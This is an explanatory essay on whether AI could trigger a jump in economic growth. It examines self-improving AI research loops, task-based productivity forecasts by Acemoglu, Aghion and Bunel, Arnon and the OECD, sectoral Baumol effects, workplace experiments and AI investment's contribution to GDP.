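Automation in the economy as a whole has been slightly slower than the pace needed. Jones and Tonetti's fit to past automation implies that people lost about 18 percent of their remaining tasks each time machines became twice as cost-effective. At Anthropic, the share of research work left to people fell from 99 to 74 percent in about half a year, according to its own figures. On a common estimate, software efficiency triples about once a year, so it would have less than doubled in that time. If better software alone drove the change, the pace would be fast enough. But Anthropic also relied on more computing power, which has been growing four- to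 fivefold a year for AI training. If a doubling of computing power counts as much as a doubling of software efficiency, people lost only about 15 percent of their tasks per doubling. A software-only loop would not have the extra computing power.

Experiments are another possible bottleneck. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, and automated researchers would have more ideas to test on the same chips. Erdil and Barnett note that if the elasticity between research labour and experiments is 0.7, a value Oberfield and Raval once estimated for labour and capital in manufacturing, self-improving software would stall before becoming ten times more efficient. The limit could be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If all other inputs stayed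 fixed and the elasticity were 0.7, then by the earlier formula for unlimited progress, even unlimited research labour would raise research output only 2.6-fold.

Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, and call it inconclusive. Chan and colleagues identify a more specific uncertainty, which is whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't sustain an acceleration, but if small experiments can predict what works at a large scale, the same chips would support much more research.

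### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop with data on existing AI. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at one, meaning that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop is then self-sustaining if an extra 4.5 points also double research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point.

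The actual gain seems to be smaller than the 15 percent per point that the loop requires. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Opus 4.8 now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for another recent model, the gain is 9 percent per point. To reach 15 percent, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive over the same period.

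Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to only 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity does.

The required gain is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite three estimates of that growth rate. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each, assuming that research effort triples every year.

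| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 7 |

On the highest estimate, a fourfold gain in productivity would already be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. The gains in METR's survey fall short in every row, so the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the margin could be small. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since each new generation of AI has helped researchers more than the last. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

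A loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose a program spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that process's computing needs to zero would double the program's efficiency, but progress would then stop until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect them first in tasks where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and later in the design of new kinds of models.

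The time needed for each round of AI improvement also limits how sudden an acceleration can be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord objects that most models treat improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in steps that take time, such as the months needed to train a new model. Ord proves that AI capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per step shrinks quickly towards zero. Otherwise growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

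If the first doubling of researchers' speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, their speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today, speed would instead end up doubling every three months, a 16-fold gain each year. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason not to take the word "singularity" literally, but a growth jump doesn't require infinite speed.

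### Is research an exception to Hanson's claim?

Even full automation would leave research outside AI at half the strength it needs to sustain an acceleration in growth. The result would be a temporary burst of growth, which could be large and last a decade or two. It would leave the economy with a higher level of output but no lasting increase in its growth rate.

AI research could sustain an acceleration in AI, but only because AI is so widely useful. Better AI can do more AI research, design chips and take over office work. Research on chess programs is also a small digital field with clear measures of success, but a stronger chess program can't improve other chess programs or do other work. Hanson's claim is about advances whose effects stay in one sector, whereas an AI that could replace researchers and then most other workers would be a general advance that started in a small sector.

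Faster progress in AI would also not be enough to make output jump. Under the condition above, if AI did all the research on software and chips but no general research and no production of goods and services, it could improve without limit while output grew no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which speed up AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output, and think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Even if AI also took over all cognitive work, output would get only a one-time boost until machines could do most physical work too.

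Automated researchers might invent better robots and so greatly shorten the time until machines can do most of the work outside research. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Automated research could therefore determine when a growth jump begins, but the jump would still require machines that can do most of the work in the rest of the economy.

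## How broad are AI's measured effects on the economy so far?

AI already does part of the work in many occupations. Forecasts of how much this will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point, mostly because economists disagree about how much of the economy AI can affect.

### Adding up the tasks

Many of these forecasts use a method that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024 and published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It applies Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of sectors:

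gain in TFP = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

In Acemoglu's calculation, tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could do or greatly speed up, produce about 20 percent of GDP. Using AI is cost-effective for 23 percent of them, which produce 4.6 percent of GDP. AI lowers the labour cost of those tasks by 27 percent, and labour is 57 percent of their total cost, so the total falls by about 15 percent. Saving 15 percent on 4.6 percent of GDP raises total factor productivity by 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as about 0.05 points a year, with a gain in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

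*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses its own numbers in the same formula and gets a result almost ten times as high. The last column shows Acemoglu's result if only that input changes.

| Input | Acemoglu (percent) | Aghion and Bunel (percent) | Acemoglu's result with this input changed (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20 | 60 | 0.21 |
| Share worth automating | 23 | 50 | 0.15 |
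| Saving in labour cost | 27 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57 | 57 | 0.07 |
| Result: TFP growth (points a year) | 0.07 | 0.68 | – |

Different figures for exposure to AI account for about half of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues that rated individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel's comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rated the abilities each job requires. The figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues is a share of tasks, not of GDP. Aghion and Bunel treat the two shares as similar because they assume that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors.

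The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, re-examined Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and estimated exposure at 40 percent. Arnon (2025) explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90 percent of. Acemoglu left out a category with a score of 0.5 because he took the score to mean half the task, but Eloundou and colleagues had defined the category as 50 to 90 percent. Arnon includes this category, and exposure would rise to 48 percent if he also gave a small weight to tasks that AI could do less than half of.

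The share worth automating comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision (software that interprets images) and reflects prices at the time. Acemoglu keeps it at 23 percent for ten years, which in effect assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel use the same research to estimate that the share would reach about 50 percent if computing costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year. Their 50 percent is the more reasonable figure, although computer vision may be a poor guide to language models.

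To estimate the saving in labour cost, Acemoglu averages two gains, 40 percent in professional writing and 14 percent in customer service. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 percent gain in programming and, for customer service, use the higher gain of about 25 percent that staff reached after a few months with the tool.

If exposure is 40 percent, half of the exposed work is worth automating and the saving stays at 27 percent, the formula gives about 0.3 points a year. This seems a fair middle estimate for the AI of 2023 and 2024. Both original forecasts predate the models of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out much longer projects on a computer.

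*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu draws conclusions about AI's whole effect on the economy after setting aside the most important ways AI could affect it. The formula supports this objection. Even if AI could do every task at no labour cost and were always profitable to use, TFP would rise by 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year over a decade, and then the gain would end. The method can't produce a lasting jump in growth with any inputs, so low forecasts are not evidence that a jump is impossible.

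Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost from automating ordinary production to be temporary. Their second method estimates AI's effect from earlier technologies. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when electricity spread in the 1920s, then fell to 1.4 percent in 1933–38. American growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with digital technology after 1995, then fell to 1.0 percent in 2008–17. If AI had a similar effect, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade.

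### Office work and manual work

Arnon's estimates by occupation show how uneven exposure is.

| Occupation group | Tasks that generative AI could automate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 75.5 |
| Business and financial operations | 68.4 |
| Computing and mathematics | 62.6 |
| Sales | 60.1 |
| Management | 49.9 |
| Teaching and libraries | 29.5 |
| Doctors, nurses and health technicians | 23.1 |
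| Transport and moving goods | 20.0 |
| Factory production | 14.4 |
| Construction and mining | 8.9 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 2.6 |

AI has no potential to replace the worker in 29 percent of American jobs. It could do less than half of the work in another 29 percent, between 90 and 99 percent of the work in more than a quarter, and all of the work in about 1 percent. By Hanson's standard, this advance is general within office work but narrow across the whole economy.

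Jones and Tonetti's task model gives a rough idea of how far this falls short of a growth jump. If AI took over the 40 percent of human work that Arnon considers exposed, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19 to about 11 percent. At σ = 0.3, output could rise at most 2.6-fold, enough for about a decade of growth at 10 percent a year. The calculation is approximate because it treats a share of wages as a share of tasks.

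Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, find the same divide between sectors. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could help with 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, information technology, publishing and professional services, but only 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15 percent of the Japanese, Italian and German economies.

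Actual use has been much narrower than exposure. In official surveys from around 2024, between 5 and 15 percent of firms in a typical country used AI. Arnon cites a survey in which 26 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. Both figures can be true because a worker may draft an occasional email with a chatbot without the firm using AI to produce anything. Early use at work spread about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s.

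Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI use will spread as earlier technologies did, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. They project that 30 to 60 percent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, with the low figure based on the spread of electricity and the high figure on that of mobile phones. AI would then add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan.

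### What concentration costs

These estimates build on Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, which calculates the gain for each sector separately before adding them up:

gain in a sector's TFP = gain on exposed tasks × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

Filippucci and colleagues assume a 30 percent gain on exposed tasks, so a sector with half its tasks exposed and 40 percent of its firms using AI would gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 percent over ten years. They, unlike Acemoglu, don't multiply by labour's share of the cost, because a programmer who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the desk. This choice alone makes their result about 1.75 times as large as it would be under his method.

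They then combine the sectors using Baqaee and Farhi's model, which allows for sales between industries and for the Baumol effect. In their main scenarios, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth.

*The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) considers a more extreme case to estimate how much concentrating AI's gains in a few sectors would reduce the total gain. In this scenario, productivity doubles in the few most exposed sectors, a concentration similar to that of the computer boom after 1995. Customers hardly respond to lower prices, and workers and machines can't move between sectors. The Baumol effect then removes a third of the total gain. If AI is combined with robotics, so that manual work improves too, the Baumol effect removes none of the gain, even under the same assumptions about customers and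 workers.

The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) illustrates how productivity gains can raise GDP more when workers are able to leave a fast-improving sector. Suppose lawyers and similar professionals produce 10 percent of GDP, their productivity doubles and the elasticity of substitution between sectors (σ) is 0.5. If they all stay in their jobs, they produce twice as much, and the relative price of their work must fall by three quarters for clients to buy it all. If some leave for other work, the price falls by half and the amount of legal work rises by about 46 percent. GDP gains 5.3 percent in the first case and 6.1 percent in the second, compared with 7.2 percent if the sector kept its share of spending. The move to a slower-improving sector can still look like a loss in productivity statistics.

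A loss of a third is modest, and it comes from deliberately harsh assumptions. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise for 65 American industries and found a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. The Baumol effect was small if demand was elastic enough or workers and capital could move. For gains of this size, breadth matters mainly because more sectors improve. The Baumol effect becomes severe only with much larger improvements, like those behind the earlier ceilings.

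In Arnon's forecast, shifts between sectors raise growth instead of lowering it. The sectors most exposed to AI, such as software and professional services, also have faster productivity growth for other reasons, and he expects AI to increase their share of the economy. AI itself adds only 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025. This effect peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as new users become scarce. By 2035, TFP is 1.5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, rising to nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The shift between sectors permanently raises annual growth by a little under 0.04 points, which accounts for almost all of the gain after 2055.

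Exposed sectors may well keep growing, since richer economies buy more professional services, but it is doubtful that lower prices will help them do so. The slides for *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) give the example of American computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by about 800 percent between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. The disagreement matters little for the chance of a growth jump, because a lasting gain of 0.04 percentage points would raise growth only from 2 to 2.04 percent.

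| Forecast | AI's effect on yearly TFP growth (percentage points) | Effect of shifts between sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Left out |
| Arnon | about 0.15 on average to 2035 | Adds slightly less than 0.04 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | Removes up to a third in an extreme case |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 | Small if demand is elastic or workers can move |
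| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 | Left out |

### Experiments on real work

The assumed gain of about 30 percent on exposed tasks comes from experiments. Filippucci and colleagues list seven in their appendix and convert the results into extra output in the same amount of time.

| Work | Participants | Reported result | Extra output for the same time (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
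| Customer service | Call-centre staff, mostly in the Philippines, 2020–21 | 15 percent more output | 15 |
| Programming | Developers from the freelance platform Upwork, 2022 | 56 percent less time | 126 |
| Professional writing | American graduates, 2022 | 40 percent less time | 67 |
| Consulting | American consultants, 2023 | 39 percent better answers | 39 |
| Writing emails | Working-age people in Britain, 2023 | 29 percent less time | 41 |
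| Programming | Staff of Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm, 2022–23 | 26 percent more output | 26 |
| Programming | Staff of Ant Group in China, 2023 | 0.53 rise in the logarithm of output | 70 |

A writer who needs 40 percent less time per text can complete 67 percent more texts in a day, but earlier forecasts counted this as a gain of 40 percent. Converting time savings into output raises the average of the seven results from 37 percent to more than 50 percent, and the average without programming from 31 percent to 41 percent. Filippucci and colleagues therefore regard their figure of 30 percent as conservative.

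All seven experiments involve work at a screen, so they provide no evidence about nursing, farming or construction. They also measure selected tasks, not whole jobs. A consultant who writes a better answer still has to find clients and persuade them to act on it. Participants used tools from 2020 to 2023, so the results probably understate what current systems can do on the same tasks.

Arnon also found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely was 0.75 percent lower in 2024 than in 2021. Employment in jobs where AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work kept growing, but much more slowly after 2022. The jobs AI could do entirely make up only about 1 percent of employment. Other causes, such as a slowdown in hiring after the pandemic, could also have affected office jobs more than manual ones.

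### Software as a weak link

Programming has some of the largest measured gains from AI, but the gains are smaller for finished products than for coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Besides code, a new release needs design, testing, review and decisions about what users want. He et al. (2026) find that review, in which a colleague checks new code, limits how much code developers can merge into the product.

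The gap between 180 and 30 percent does not by itself show that coding is hard to substitute for other work. It could also mean that coding is a small part of the work. Under the production function used earlier, with the other work held fixed, two quite different cases fit the figures:

- If coding is a quarter of the work behind a release and σ is 1, multiplying it by 2.8 raises releases by about 30 percent. Multiplying it by 2.8 again would add another 30 percent.
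- If coding is half of the work and σ is 0.3, the same increase also raises releases by about 30 percent. But even unlimited coding could never raise them by more than 35 percent, so most of the possible gain has already happened.

The finding on review favours the second case, because a shortage of reviewers would hold back releases however much code developers wrote. Coding activity may also overstate the amount of useful work if AI writes longer programs or splits its work into more changes. In either case, a large increase in coding activity has led to a much smaller increase in finished software.

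AI might take over review and testing too. Much of this work happens on a computer, so software firms could remove their weak links sooner than builders or hospitals. The next limit might be how many new programs customers want or have time to learn.

### Productivity and AI investment

A broad effect from AI should appear in output per hour. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for American businesses outside farming, output per hour grew by about 1 percent a year in the 2010s and by an average of 2.2 percent a year from late 2022 to early 2026. The rise is statistically significant, but the 2010s were an unusually slow decade. According to MIT, American productivity growth has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1947, so the recent rate is close to normal.

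AI probably explains only a small part of the change. An extra 1.15 points a year for three and a half years adds up to about 4 percent more output per hour. If a quarter of workers used AI for a tenth of their working time and produced 30 percent more during that time, output per hour would be about 0.8 percent higher, or a fifth of the change. Doubling the number of users would raise that share to two fifths. Arnon's estimate for 2025 is far lower, at 0.01 points.

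Spending on AI can also raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it. VoxEU's *From AI investment to GDP growth* (2026) separates three effects on the American economy:

1. Building data centres and buying computers counts as investment, which is part of GDP. A sizeable part of this spending goes abroad, because GDP excludes imported equipment.
2. Firms that supply AI services add value, which appears in industries such as computer systems design and data processing.
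3. Firms that use AI may become more productive or reorganise their work. The column expects the largest effects to come from here.

The first effect lasts only while spending keeps rising. If AI investment increases from 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP in a year, and half of the extra spending goes on imports, it adds 0.25 points to GDP growth that year. If investment then stays at 1.5 percent, the contribution almost disappears. To keep adding 0.25 points a year for a decade, investment would have to rise by half a percent of GDP every year, reaching 6 percent.

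The first two effects are also narrow, because they come from construction, equipment and a few technology industries. An investment boom can raise GDP growth even if hospitals, shops and farms don't use the new data centres. Only the third effect could show that AI is improving work across the economy.

Investment can still be useful evidence about later productivity. In a 2026 talk for the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, the economist Jonathan Haskel based a forecast on how much firms invest in software, data and other intangible assets, and on how much these investments have contributed to growth in the past. His central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. This is near the upper end of the task-based forecasts, even though his method doesn't use exposure ratings.

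### More general systems

Almost every input to these forecasts describes AI that helps people with particular tasks. Eloundou and colleagues based their ratings on the language models of 2023, and the forecasts base their assumed speed of adoption on technologies that needed people to operate them. Arnon leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation. Aghion and Bunel leave out the automation of research, which they think could permanently raise growth by an amount that is hard to quantify.

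Economists could update the ratings for newer models, and exposure would probably rise, but the new ratings would not show whether the remaining tasks are close to automation or decades away. Hanson pictures automation as water rising over a landscape of tasks, where a wide plateau represents many tasks that are about equally hard to automate. Machines that are slightly too weak or too expensive for those tasks automate none of them, so productivity figures from just before the water reached the plateau could look as ordinary as today's. The figures would look the same if the remaining tasks were steeply harder to automate, as Jones and Tonetti's curve implies, and most manual work stayed out of reach for decades.
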